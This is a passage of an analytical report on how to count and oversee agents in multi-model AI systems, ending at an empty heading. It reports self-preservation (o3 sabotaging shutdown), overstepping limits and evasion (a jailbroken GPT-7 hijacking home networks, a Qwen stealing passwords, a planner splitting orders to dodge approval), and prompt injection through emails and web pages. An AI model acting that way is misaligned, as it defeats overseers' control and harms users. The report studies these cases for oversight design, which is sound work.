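In one version of the story, a man tricks GPT-7 into ignoring its safety rules and tells it to take over home networks by posing as a helpful service. GPT-7 starts fifteen Qwens, and they lay a trap for an innocent Claude. To hold the man responsible, investigators need to trace the break-in back to his account. They don't need to decide whether the sixteen programs in between are one agent or sixteen.

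Thick identity matters when no human planned the crime or could easily have prevented it. Arbel and colleagues think the law will then have to influence AI agents directly, by penalizing them for harmful plans. This works only if the agents respond to penalties and the penalties fall on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the second condition with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does something wrong. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, punishing only one will not deter either of them. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

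One proposal is to count agents by counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. It resembles John Locke's view of persons, on which mental states belong to the same thinker if they tend to interact the way mental states normally do. The proposal doesn't require consciousness or a continuing body. On this account, a collection of AIs counts as one agent if it behaves as though it were pursuing one set of goals.

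On this proposal, identical weights do very little to determine how many agents there are. Two Claudes might run on the same weights, with one instructed to book the user a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. Both might be content if the user gets some flight, or each might try to stop the other. Even identical instructions might not give them a shared goal, because some goals are *indexical*, meaning they refer to whoever has them. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. Similarly, eighteen Claudes that all want the user to get help can work towards one goal, but they are rivals if each wants to be the one who helps.

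The twins also show a weakness in the proposal. Accomplices may share a goal and protect each other, and courts can punish them both without deciding that they are one person. The two friends choosing between cafés also had identical interests but could still fail to act as a single agent would. Shared goals may therefore be a reason to *sanction* two AIs together without making them one agent. Locke's idea that the states must interact is stricter. If one Claude knows which networks are private and another wants to avoid them, they count as one agent only if the first one's knowledge affects what the second does.

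### Why behaviour is weak evidence

Arbel and colleagues list the difficulty of identifying an AI's goals among the main obstacles to thick identity. An AI's goals come from its training, instructions and surroundings together, and nobody can read them off the weights, even with access. We have to infer them from behaviour, and the same behaviour often fits several goals. Two Claudes might both inspect a router's settings, one to speed up the connection and the other to find a way into the house next door. A third might compare prices for a new router, which is different behaviour but serves the same goal as the first.

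Changing the consequences of an action can help, as it did with the delivery system that might have wanted tips or afternoon arrivals, but we have to know whose consequences to change. If we punish Anna for what Betty does, Betty will carry on whether she is indifferent to Anna or shares all her interests, so we learn nothing from the result. We could distinguish the two cases by punishing Betty alone, because she would stop only if she were indifferent to Anna's success. But to do this, we must already know which twin is Betty. With AI instances, we could learn this from a log that reliably records which instance did what, even if it contained nothing about their goals.

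Shutdown experiments show how hard such results are to interpret. Arbel and colleagues recount that in 2025 Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when their instructions said that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend their self-interest to their copies. That may be right, but the new wording also made shutdown sound much more like death, which could have had the same effect on a model with no view about its copies. A better test would compare instructions that differ only in how many copies they mention.

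The answer would matter in practice. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because of the risk that models will act to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues observe that this promise can reduce that risk only if what a model is trying to preserve survives with the weights. Keeping the weights will not help if the model's goals belong to one conversation. They don't expect anyone to settle such questions by inspecting AIs. Instead, they propose a new type of company run by AIs, in which control over money and computing power would give the AIs reasons to sort themselves by their goals.

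### Are these systems multi-agent at all?

Perhaps few parts of a system built from several models are agents. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) objects to calling most systems of several language models "multi-agent". Computer scientists have studied multi-agent systems since the 1980s and expect an intelligent agent to respond to its environment, take initiative, and cooperate or compete with others. La Malfa and colleagues accept that language models can do the first two. But developers mostly train them to answer users, not to deal with each other, and the cooperation usually comes from a script or an *orchestrator*, a component that tells the others what to do and passes their outputs along.

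They also looked for work on asynchronous systems, in which agents work at their own pace and may receive a message while busy with something else. They found only 22 works that explicitly model or discuss this, in a field that by one count has produced more than 1,400 articles. They add that some so-called multi-agent systems are really *ensembles* in the statistical sense, which combine many independent answers to one question. If ten copies of a model each solve a sum and the system takes the most common answer, the copies are more like one person checking their arithmetic ten times than like a committee.

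Newer systems weaken part of this objection. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents and decides how to divide the work itself instead of following a fixed script. But the sub-agents still do what the directing model tells them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that specialisation in today's AI collectives is often superficial, and that the gains often come from doing many things at once.

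La Malfa and colleagues also set a higher standard for agency than this report does. The definition used here requires representations and goals but no social skills, so a hermit can be an agent. Even if they are right that the parts of these systems lack autonomy, the whole may still be one agent. The actor and the critic in the delivery system did not negotiate or understand each other, but together they behaved like an agent that wanted tips.

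A system can also look like one agent because of how it presents itself. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (Boer and Sileno 2018, revised in October 2026 to cover current AI agents) distinguishes an external view of a system from an internal one. A company looks like a single actor to its customers and like an arrangement of roles to its staff. Similarly, an agent harness, another name for a scaffold, can make many components look like one coherent agent by hiding them behind a single interface. In the story, Alexa announces the result of the whole swarm's work.

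Boer and Sileno think we rightly treat something as an agent when attributing beliefs and aims to it gives reliable predictions. An interface can tempt us to make such attributions even when the predictions are unreliable. A travel website gives a customer one answer, but the airlines behind it may be trying to undercut each other. Similarly, a household's system might include Alexa, which recommends the fastest connection, and a Qwen that is secretly collecting passwords for somebody else. Someone who treats that system as a single helpful agent will predict the recommendation but not the theft.

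We can also make the opposite mistake and count too many agents. A scaffold may present a "writer" and a "checker" as two agents when they are barely distinct. Boer and Sileno warn that a checker that runs on the same model and reads the same material as the writer will treat the writer's work as its own and defend it. They say the checker can challenge the work effectively only if it sees just part of the information the writer has. That would make the checker more independent, but it wouldn't settle whether the checker is a second agent or a better-designed part of the first.

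Genewein and colleagues suggest that future AI agents with human-level general intelligence could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, with beliefs and aims that may differ from those of their members. Developers might build these groups deliberately, or the groups might emerge from markets in AI services. This forecast draws on List and Pettit's theory and is not evidence that any existing system is a group agent.

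Their extreme case, a collective made up entirely of copies of one agent, fits that theory less well than it first seems. The lift company's directors had a discursive dilemma only because they disagreed. Copies with the same evidence and instructions would mostly give the same verdicts, so the group's view would mostly match each member's. Copies could disagree if they had read different things, so the variety that a board gets from having different people would have to come from differences in the copies' contexts.

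### Where the unity criteria disagree

Philosophers' criteria for groups of people give several counts for the eighteen Claudes. Suppose one reports that the contractor's access point is the fastest, another that anyone may use an open network, and a third that this network is not open. For List and Pettit, it matters whether some procedure turns these reports into a consistent position that constrains what the swarm does next. If it does, the swarm may be an agent in addition to its members, which would make nineteen agents. But if the original Claude decides and the copies obey, the swarm is not an agent distinct from the original.

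Rovane's account could give a count of one in the same circumstances. On her view, the thoughts that members pool belong to the group, and only the thoughts they don't pool belong to smaller agents. A Claude that exists for twenty minutes to measure a network has no such thoughts. If the Claudes work out together what to do, given everything any of them knows, no thoughts are left to make up eighteen further agents.

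By Lewis-Martin's test, the swarm might not be a group. The copies depend on the original to start them, but the original would keep running without them, so their processes do not sustain each other. By the looser standard he applies to the human chain on the beach, the swarm might be an agent until the job was done. MeshBoost is a further complication, because if it relies on households for data and their systems rely on it for maps, the mutual dependence extends well beyond the house.

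The criteria also give different results for GPT-7. Hess would probably treat it as an outside consultant, however useful its advice. It is harder to exclude under List and Pettit's criterion, because GPT-7's analysis feeds into the final plan just as a copy's measurements do. A causal test could include or exclude it, depending on which grouping better predicts the system's behaviour. For example, researchers could make the neighbours' networks slower than the household's own and see which components change their plans together. They might find that MeshBoost kept sending the same maps while the Claudes and GPT-7 all switched to a different route.

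Nobody can run that test on the original Qwens, since they no longer exist. But Beckmann and Butlin's point about servers implies that a model with the same weights, given the same transcript, would return to almost the same internal state. If somebody had kept the Qwens' weights and full records, investigators could restart close copies from the moment before the break-in, change what was at stake, and see what the copies did. For build 3847.20b, investigators would first have to find a record of what it had read.

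## Is a multi-model system fixed by its components, or also by who directs it?

Investigators who restarted the Qwens from their old weights and records would have the same parts in the same state, but the household's owner would no longer be directing them. Whether that would be the same system depends on whether a system's identity rests partly on who directs it.

Nadia owns a village shop and uses an AI system to order its stock. One instance of a large model plans the week's orders. Two instances of a smaller model work for it, one forecasting sales from the till records and the other writing to suppliers. All three share a file of past orders, prices and promises. A routing program, which is ordinary code, decides which instance receives each message and sends off the finished orders. Nadia has told the system to keep the shelves full for under £3,000 a week and to waste as little food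 as possible.

Wilson and Harris developed their ideas about constitution for things like statues, persons and human groups, so applying them to Nadia's system is an inference from their work. Wilson's conditions concern matter, and a model's weights are numbers, so the best candidates for the system's constituents are the chips that run the instances and the disks that hold the file. The same chips may serve thousands of other customers, but Coincidence requires only that the system share its space and matter with its own constituents, so two customers' systems can overlap. If they ran on exactly the same chips, we would have to tell them apart by how each is organised, as with the faculty and the bridge club.

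### Four answers

On the *components view*, the instances, the file and the router guarantee that there is an agent once they are connected and running, just as interlocking links guarantee that there is a chain. One reason to accept this view is that the definition of an agent does not mention anyone in charge. The system represents what is on the shelves, aims to keep them full, and orders bread because the bread is running low. If a freak accident in a data centre produced an exact copy of the system, the copy would go through the same steps, although nobody had asked it to.

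On the *direction view*, Nadia's direction is an outside condition that helps make the system the agent it is. Wilson's work offers two arguments for this. The first is that what a mind's states are about depends partly on its surroundings. The accidental copy has never had any connection with a shop, so it is doubtful that its forecasts are about bread. But this argument is at least as good a reason to count the shop's till and suppliers as outside conditions as it is to count Nadia's direction. The second is that an artefact's intended function helps make it what it is, and Nadia decided that this system is for buying stock.

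On the *joint view*, which follows Harris, an agent of this kind needs both the right inner organisation and the right outside conditions. Nadia can still give instructions to a system whose router has crashed, but its three instances will not buy anything together if they cannot reach each other. A system that works perfectly also has nothing to pursue until someone gives it a task. On this view, the working arrangement of the components and Nadia's direction of them together guarantee that the agent exists, but neither does so alone.

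On the *wide view*, Nadia is part of the agent. She tells the planner what matters and approves any order over £500. When she counts the tins in the back room at the planner's request, she does the same sort of job as the instance that reads the till records. If we count that instance as a part because of what it contributes, it seems arbitrary to leave Nadia out because she is a person.

The wide view turns an outside condition into an inside one. Let *A*⁺ be the arrangement in which the components work together *and* Nadia directs them, and let *G*⁺ be the existence of the wider agent. *A*⁺ holds exactly when *A* and *D* both hold. The joint view's claim

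□((*A* and *D*) → *G*)

therefore gives way to

□(*A*⁺ → *G*⁺).

This has the form of compositional constitution, because the arrangement of the parts is now enough. We have only moved *D* from the description of the surroundings to the description of the parts, without changing anything in the shop.

Counting the director as a part does not show that the original system was compositional. If we counted the sea as part of an island, an arrangement of land and water would guarantee the resulting whole, but that whole would not be the island, because an island is not partly made of sea. Similarly, *G*⁺ concerns a whole that has a living person as a part. The system Nadia pays for each month has no such part, so by Leibniz's Law they are not the same thing.

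Widening the boundary to include Nadia also brings in new outside conditions, because she can direct the system only if she owns the shop and holds the account. If we make those conditions internal too, the bank and the land registry become parts of the agent that buys bread. Wilson's stricter rule would exclude Nadia because it does not allow persons to be constituents, so the wide view depends on the more permissive rule from his 2005 paper.

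### Three tests

The views differ over what happens when we change the principal and keep the parts, or change the parts and keep the principal.

| Test | Components view | Direction view | Joint view | Wide view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people each direct an exact copy | Two agents of the same kind | Two agents that differ in what they are | Two agents that differ in what they are | Two agents with different people as parts |
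| Nadia replaces all the models but keeps the purpose | Same agent if enough of the old arrangement remains | Same agent | Same agent if the new models take over the old roles | Probably the same agent, since Nadia and the file remain |
| Nadia leaves and the system keeps running | Same agent | Depends on whether past direction is enough | Depends on whether past direction is enough | The agent loses a part and may end |

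For the first test, suppose that Oskar owns a shop in the next village and runs a copy of Nadia's system. His till records and typed instructions happen to match hers word for word, and both systems decide to order forty loaves for "my shop". An engineer who examined only the components could not tell which system was Nadia's. But if the loaves her system ordered arrive at Oskar's shop, its order has gone wrong, whereas the loaves his system ordered are supposed to go there. The two systems therefore differ in what counts as success, even though they match internally.

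This is good evidence that something outside the components matters, but the shops differ as well as the principals. We can isolate the principal by keeping the shop fixed. Nadia sells it to Oskar one night, along with the account, and he changes no settings. The system places the same orders for the same shelves and keeps the promises in the file, but it now acts on Oskar's behalf, and he is the one who can correct it. It would be strange to say that the sale ended one agent and started another, just as a company does not end when somebody buys all its shares.

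The second test is a problem for the direction view. Suppose that in June Nadia replaces all three instances with another developer's models but keeps the file, the router and the task. The new planner reads that the old one promised the baker a standing order, and it honours the promise. There is a good case that the same agent continues, as a court does when its judges are replaced. The components view can accept this too, because Constituent Necessitation requires only that something of the constituents' type remain, at least partly, and another developer's language models may well be of the same type.

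Now suppose Nadia also deletes the file, discards the router and buys a rival company's product. She then has a new buyer, much as someone who dismisses one accountant and hires another has a new accountant. This change is hard to explain on the direction view if she directs both products to the same purpose for the same shop. The joint view gives the better result, because it requires continuity in the organisation as well as in the direction.

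In the third test, Nadia dies on a Sunday night, and on Monday morning the system orders bread. A defender of the wide view has to say either that the agent ended overnight or that it survives without a principal, as a court survives a vacancy. The second is more plausible, but it implies that the principal was not essential to the agent.

On the direction view, whether the system survives Nadia's death depends on whether it needs someone who can direct it now or only needs to have been directed in the past. Wilson requires the outside conditions to hold during the period of constitution, which might suggest that they lapse when Nadia dies. However, it is still true on Monday that Nadia set the system's task, just as it is still true of *David* that Michelangelo carved it. If past direction is enough, the system remains what it was, but then it does not matter who is in charge now. If the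 system needs someone who can direct it now, an agent stopped existing on Sunday, even though nothing changed in the data centre and the bread purchases continue.

That last result is much easier to accept if it means only that the system is no longer *Nadia's buyer* than if it means there is no longer any agent. The components view better explains what makes the system an agent at all, at least while it stays connected to the shop, and the joint view better explains what makes it a particular person's agent. Similarly, the actors who imitated the Supreme Court could act as a body without being appointed, but they would have needed to be appointed to be a court.

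### Stored prompts and live instructions

A scaffold includes its prompts, so the task Nadia typed on the first day is part of the system. Her message on a Wednesday in August, "no more strawberries", becomes text in the planner's context just as the original task did, even though it seems to come from outside. If the router saves the message to the file, it is a stored prompt by Thursday. Stored and live instructions differ only in timing, so this distinction cannot mark the system's boundary.

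It is more useful to separate the text of an instruction from the act of giving it. The text becomes part of the system when the system receives it, but Nadia's act of sending it happens outside the system, and her authority to send a different instruction tomorrow also lies outside. Suppose a supplier's email and a message from Nadia both contain the sentence "The owner wants 500 crates of strawberries". The system should treat the two messages differently, and it can do so if the router labels each message with its sender.

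That label is also inside the system, but it can be wrong. If the supplier has stolen Nadia's password, the label will show her as the sender even though the supplier was at the keyboard. The components can therefore contain a record of who is directing the system, but whether that record is true depends on a fact outside them.

The components view predicts behaviour so well because Nadia's direction affects the system's behaviour almost entirely through text, which a full description of the components includes. Her authority ends when she dies, but the text remains, so the system behaves on Monday as it would have if she were alive. The difference appears only when something needs correcting.

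Training also makes it harder to separate a system's components from its direction. The developer shaped the weights long before Nadia opened her account, perhaps by rewarding the model for keeping to budgets. This too was direction, though by someone other than the present principal. Its results are now part of the components, so a description of the system on any given day includes much that came from earlier direction.

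### Does a new principal only change what the system does?

One could object that a new principal changes what a system does, not what it is. A taxi driver who takes one passenger to the station and the next to the hospital is still the same driver. On this objection, "Nadia's buyer" is only a description that the system satisfies for a while, like "boxer" in Sam's case.

Wilson answers the parallel charge about statues by saying that a statue's relation to its surroundings is part of being a statue. One could likewise say that serving Nadia is part of being her buyer.

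By itself, this reply proves too much. We could also define a "station driver" as something that essentially drives one particular passenger to the station, and it would come into existence whenever that passenger got into the taxi. This is the many-many problem again. To answer the objection, we need a reason to think the relation to a principal is more fundamental than the relation to a passenger.

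One possible reason is that the taxi driver has goals of her own. She wants to earn a living and avoid accidents. These goals explain why she takes passengers at all, and they stay the same from one passenger to the next. Some AI systems may be similar. If training has given the models in Nadia's system a stable aim, such as helping whoever they work for, a new principal is like a new passenger and the objection succeeds.

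But a system may have no lasting goals apart from its task. Suppose Oskar takes over the account, wipes the file and sets the same models to write appeals against parking fines. The resulting system shares no goals or commitments with Nadia's buyer, and no beliefs except those stored in the weights, so there is little reason to call it the same agent. It is more like a bowling club formed by the twelve former members of a jury, which has the same members but is a different group.

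This reply supports the direction view less than it may seem to. The parking system is a new agent because Oskar put different goals into it and removed memories, and both changes were inside the system. He was already a new principal when he bought the shop and left the settings alone, but the agent stayed the same. Nadia could also have created the parking system herself, without any change of principal.

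Malfunction gives the direction view a better argument. Suppose a disk error changes Nadia's weekly limit in the file from £3,000 to £30,000, and the system buys far too much cheese. The system is doing well by the goal now stored in its components, so we have to mention what Nadia wanted it to do to explain why it has gone wrong. If having a standard it can fail to meet in this way is part of being a buying system, the source of that standard is part of what the system is. A defender of the components view could answer that the system is both an agent succeeding at a bad goal and a broken tool. Both descriptions are true, but an engineer who had only the first would not know what to repair.

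### Extended and scaffolded agents

Some philosophers treat a person and a device the person thinks with as one extended system. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that both such systems and groups can be autonomous agents. Like Lewis-Martin, Tomczyk starts from the enactivist view of agents, which also requires an agent to be the source of its own activity.

A bacterium swimming towards glucose is a simple example of something acting to reach a state that is good for it. A candle flame also keeps itself going by exchanging matter with its surroundings, but we would not call it an agent. Enactivists add that an agent's norms must be its own, so that nobody outside imposes or polices them.

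If we don't count Nadia as part of the system, it seems to fail this requirement, because she sets the budget and checks the orders. Her direction would then be a reason to deny that the system is an autonomous agent, rather than something that completes it. If we do count her as a part, the rules come from inside the system. Tomczyk holds that extended systems and groups can meet the enactivists' conditions without being alive, because they have living components. This gives the wide view some support that does not depend on Nadia counting tins. Tomczyk sets aside whether a wholly artificial system could meet the conditions.

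But the wider agent gets its norms from Nadia, who was already an autonomous agent before she opened the account, so we need some way to distinguish an extended agent from Nadia with a good tool. If she and the planner work out a buying policy over several months that neither would have reached alone, and both then hold to it, there is some case for a joint agent. If she types one line and goes on holiday, it is more natural to say that the system is acting *for* her than that she is acting as part of it.

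Agency in general also does not require a system to make its own norms. An employee who follows an employer's rules is still an agent. Tomczyk is concerned with autonomous agency, but a system can have goals and act on them wherever the goals came from. Nadia's system could therefore fail the enactivists' test and still be an agent in the broader sense.

The idea of a *scaffolded agent* suggests a different boundary. It comes from an analogy with the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's account of reproduction. A bacterium reproduces with its own machinery, but a virus is a scaffolded reproducer because it relies on the machinery of a cell. By analogy, a scaffolded agent pursues its goal through goal-directed machinery that is not its own. A carpenter with a hammer would not qualify, since a hammer does not pursue anything. (The "scaffold" in this analogy is the host, not the software around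 a model.)

The analogy fits Nadia's task better than it fits Nadia. The task specifies a goal, but nothing happens until a planner and some workers receive it. These models can pursue almost any goal, but someone has to supply one. Still, the task is not an agent by itself, because a sentence about full shelves does not represent how full the shelves are. There is an agent only when the models are working on the task, and by then the text of the task is inside the system.

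A virus cannot reproduce without a cell, but the cell is not part of the virus. Likewise, even if Nadia's system could do nothing without her, it would not follow that she was part of it. The case for the wide view therefore has to rest on what she does alongside the other components, such as approving orders and counting tins.

### How much did people direct the enzyme search?

People disagree about how a search that Anthropic ran in 2026 was directed. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with finding an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Its gene lies beside repeated DNA that resembles CRISPR, a bacterial system that scientists have adapted for gene editing. When Anthropic announced the find, nobody there knew what the system did.

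Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that the team wrote one research brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. For each task, one agent planned and did the work while another reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input and took 949 sessions, which is presumably the source of the widely reported figure of 950 agents. All the agents ran the same model, Claude Mythos 5.

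The discovery came from a side investigation. An agent that was reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme noticed a repeating pattern. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. Altogether, the agents sent the scientists 19 reports.

During those 21.5 hours the agents, like Nadia's system when she is on holiday, had a brief but no live instructions. The scientists had also given them five example enzymes, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which adds that the scientists did not describe their exact prompts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports Anthropic's position that its researchers contributed only the initial instructions and the laboratory experiments. Even on that account,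 people decided what the agents would look for and tested what they found.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, doubts that the agents worked as independently as this suggests. He and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing their results, and he had shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript with Claude. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says that information about his team's work may somehow have reached the model in training, but he thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. He says he cannot show that Anthropic deliberately took the work.

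Mestre's two explanations differ on where the guidance came from. If his findings entered the training data, the guidance was in the weights, and so among the components, before anyone wrote the brief. If the scientists steered the search, the guidance came from the principal's side and reached the agents as prompts and examples. The Irish Times quotes Anthropic's denial that it trained Claude on user transcripts or that its molecular biology team had access to them. If the denial is true, it answers the first explanation but not the second, since expert scientists could have written a revealing brief without seeing Mestre's work.

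Other scientists disagree about what to emphasise. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, says AI agents are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". He notes that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thinks the agents received a broad direction and then had to judge for themselves what was interesting, which he calls a real shift. Both could be right, because Finkelstein is describing who set up the search and Sudre is describing what happened once it was running.

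The authors had the expertise to steer the search, but that does not show how much they did. The 21.5 hours without human input are better evidence of the agents' independence, but only for that stage. A request for new reverse transcriptases leaves many choices open in a database of that size. The five examples could have narrowed those choices slightly or a lot, depending on how closely they resembled the enzyme the agents eventually found.

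Researchers could test this by rerunning the search with the same weights and scaffold, but either removing the five examples or replacing them with five less similar enzymes, and counting how often the agents still reported the repeats. They would need many runs, because only one agent noticed the pattern, on a side path, and might easily miss it next time. If the agents kept finding the pattern without the examples, the components and a short brief would be enough to explain the result. If they found it only with the examples, the scientists' choice of examples would deserve much more of the credit.

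Rerunning the agents could not settle whether the discoverer includes the scientists. On the wide view, the scientists are part of the system that made the discovery, so that system needed no outside guidance, but Claude did not make the discovery alone. On the components view, the agents found the pattern using the text they had, and the scientists supplied that text and confirmed the finding. If a university had given the same model the same brief and examples, its agents might have filed the same 19 reports, but different scientists would have decided which of them to test.

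## Where should oversight of a multi-model system be placed?

Somebody has to notice if the system that orders Nadia's stock starts buying the wrong things, whether or not she is part of that system. Oversight means testing a system, monitoring and correcting it, and assigning responsibility for what it does. An overseer could examine each component separately, examine the assembled system, or control the outside conditions, meaning who directs the system, for what purpose and with what permissions.

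The table shows five things that could go wrong in the shop. The system may spend £3,000 a week, and Nadia has to approve any order over £500.

| What goes wrong | Test of each component | Test of the assembled system | Check on principal, purpose and permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecaster expects to sell too much bread | Catches it | Shows the waste, but not always the cause | Misses it while spending stays under the limits |
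| The forecaster counts loaves, and the planner reads the figure as trays of twelve | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it only if the order is large enough to need approval |
| The planner splits an £800 order in two to avoid asking Nadia | Catches it only if the test includes the approval rule | Catches it if the test includes a large order | A limit per order misses it, but a daily limit for each supplier stops it |
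| A disk error raises the weekly limit to £30,000 | Misses it | Misses it if the test came before the error | A separate limit at the bank stops it |
| A supplier steals Nadia's password and orders strawberries | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if logging in takes more than a password |

### Testing each component

Component tests are easy to repeat, and they show which part needs repair. The developer can give the forecaster last year's till records, compare its forecasts with what the shop sold, and replace it if it does badly. But the forecaster and the planner could both pass their own tests even if "40" means loaves in one and trays in the other.

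Parts that communicate perfectly can also produce a result that nobody would predict from one of them. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied populations of identical models playing a naming game. According to their 2025 preprint, the game pairs two random copies at each step, and each picks one of two words, such as "her" or "his". Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each copy remembers only its last five encounters, and none has the goal of getting the whole population to agree.

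Flint and colleagues used four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and eleven pairs of words. They ran each population of 24 copies 1,000 times and compared the word it settled on with the word a single copy tended to choose before any interaction. Interaction sometimes strengthened an existing preference and sometimes created one that single copies didn't have. With "straight" and "gay", single copies of Llama and GPT-4o initially favoured "straight", but their populations mostly settled on "gay". With "her" and "his", single copies of all four models behaved almost identically, yet populations of two models settled on "her" and populations of the other two settled on "his".

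Two copies can settle on a different word from the one each tends to choose first. To use invented numbers, suppose each copy opens with word A 60% of the time and keeps any word that produces a match, but picks B 90% of the time after a mismatch. They match immediately on A in 36% of games and on B in 16%. Nearly all of the remaining 48% end on B, so the pair settles on B about 63% of the time, although someone who tested only each copy's opening word would have expected A.

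The number of copies also affects which word they settle on. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in populations of six or more. When GPT-4o populations chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs ending on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as the populations grew. Beyond a certain size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word, but that size ranged from two copies to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A developer who tests ten copies and sells a product that runs a thousand could therefore miss a bias.

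These models are old, and choosing between two words is a very simple task. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports related results for newer models, including GPT-5 mini, in groups of 20 to 500. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed the same or increased slightly, while the models' own bias towards one opinion tended to weaken. The paper concludes that larger groups are probably at least as prone to collective misalignment as groups of 50.

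Component tests can still be useful. To simulate large populations without running thousands of language models, Flint and colleagues measured how likely one model was to choose each word in every possible state of its memory, then simulated the encounters from those probabilities. The results closely matched direct runs, so information about a single component was enough to predict the population, given the rule for pairing copies. Testing a copy only with an empty memory, however, was misleading.

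A complete test was possible because the memory was so small. Each remembered encounter involves two words with two options each, so a memory of up to *H* encounters has

1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4ᴴ = (4ᴴ⁺¹ − 1)/3

possible states. For five encounters that makes 1,365, and for ten it makes about 1.4 million. Nadia's planner reads emails, prices and old promises, so nobody could list everything it might have in its context.

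The bias of these populations matters whether or not they are agents. Flint and colleagues did not test whether a population would change its behaviour to protect its favoured word, as an agent that wanted the word to win would. If a thousand copies of a hiring assistant drifted towards favouring one group of applicants, the other applicants would suffer even if the copies did not form a group agent.

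### Testing the assembled system

Many safety tests put questions to a model without a scaffold. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers do not show how the model will act inside one. In their example, a model answering a questionnaire reads that its developer will retire its weights tomorrow and that it can secretly copy itself, and it must say whether it would do so. An agent working at that company would instead receive messages from colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy, a list of files, and a cheerful email that mentions the replacement in passing. Nothing in this material presents copying as an option or points out that there is a decision to make.

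Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe four differences between the two situations. The agent's inputs are longer and messier. Its outputs can be any sequence of actions its tools allow, whereas a questionnaire usually offers a few fixed answers. It acts over many steps and responds to what happens. The scaffold also changes how the model reaches a decision, for example by giving it a memory or making it write a plan.

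They call their evidence preliminary, and it varies in strength. In one experiment they cite, a scaffold raised the share of a model's solutions that beat the median human in machine-learning competitions from 13.6% to 59.1%. This shows that scaffolds change what a model *can* do, but it is weaker evidence about what the model is inclined to do. Other findings are more relevant. Models that refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out when they run as agents, even without a jailbreak. In another experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not when it acted as an agent.

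A trial of the whole system avoids much of this problem. Nadia's developer could run it for a simulated month with invented suppliers, which would reveal the confusion over trays and perhaps the split orders. But the trial would cover only the arrangement tested. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that other companies can put a model into scaffolds its developer has never seen. The shop's own system will also change as its file fills with prices and promises, so a trial in March may not show how it will behave in August. Someone has to keep checking a record of what the system does and retest it when a component changes.

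### Checking who directs it and what it may do

A spending limit set at the bank prevents overspending whether the cause is a disk error, a bad forecast or a thief. The bank does not need to know how many models the system contains or whether they form one agent. Restricting permissions in this way is therefore especially useful where component and system tests are least reliable, provided the system cannot change its own permissions.

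Permissions do little to prevent harm that stays within their limits. A budget would not stop the system from sending the baker a deceptive letter, which costs nothing, or from spending a permitted £2,900 on fish that nobody will buy. Checking the purpose helps because someone can compare what the system is doing with what Nadia wanted. Checking the principal can detect a stolen account, but it would not detect a problem if Nadia herself told the system to cheat her suppliers.

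The evidence on group size and scaffolds does not support the view that a system's director is part of what the system is. Flint and colleagues varied the models, the words and the number of copies, while Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young compare a bare model with the same model in a scaffold. Both concern arrangement and setting, and neither compares different principals. Even if changing the principal did change a system's behaviour, this would show only that the principal influences the system. Wholesale prices also influence what Nadia's system buys, and nobody thinks they are part of it. These results are compatible with all four answers about direction.

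### Are specialised components easier to steer?

Although interaction is hard to predict, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* that a multi-agent system is safer than one large model. They recommend building systems from components whose information, actions and resources developers have deliberately limited.

One advantage is that designers can avoid dangerous combinations of permissions. An agent that can read private data, read untrusted web pages and send messages to anyone is a security risk, because a hostile page could instruct it to send the data out. In the shop, the instance that reads suppliers' emails does not need Nadia's bank details, so a supplier who hides an instruction in an email can't obtain them through that instance alone. Narrow components are also easier to test, because each should do only a few things. Hyland and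 colleagues add that people can record and inspect the messages between components, whereas what happens inside a large model is hard to interpret.

They accept that limited parts can behave unexpectedly together, and reply that overseers can watch the messages for signs of this. They also accept that the component that assigns the work could become as powerful as the single large model they want to avoid. They suggest restricting that component too, having several such components check each other, or referring important decisions to people. They do not claim that their approach is best for every task, and they are proposing research rather than reporting experiments.

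The naming game is a hard case for oversight that relies on limiting components or checking their messages. Its players could only choose between two words and remember five encounters, but populations of them still reversed the players' preferences. Each message was one ordinary word, so a record of them would have contained nothing suspicious. Someone would have had to count the words across the whole population to see the bias. However, because the players were so limited, Flint and colleagues could measure every state of a player's memory and predict the outcome. Limiting components can make it feasible to work out what a system will do, but somebody still has to analyze the system as a whole.

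### Who answers for the system?

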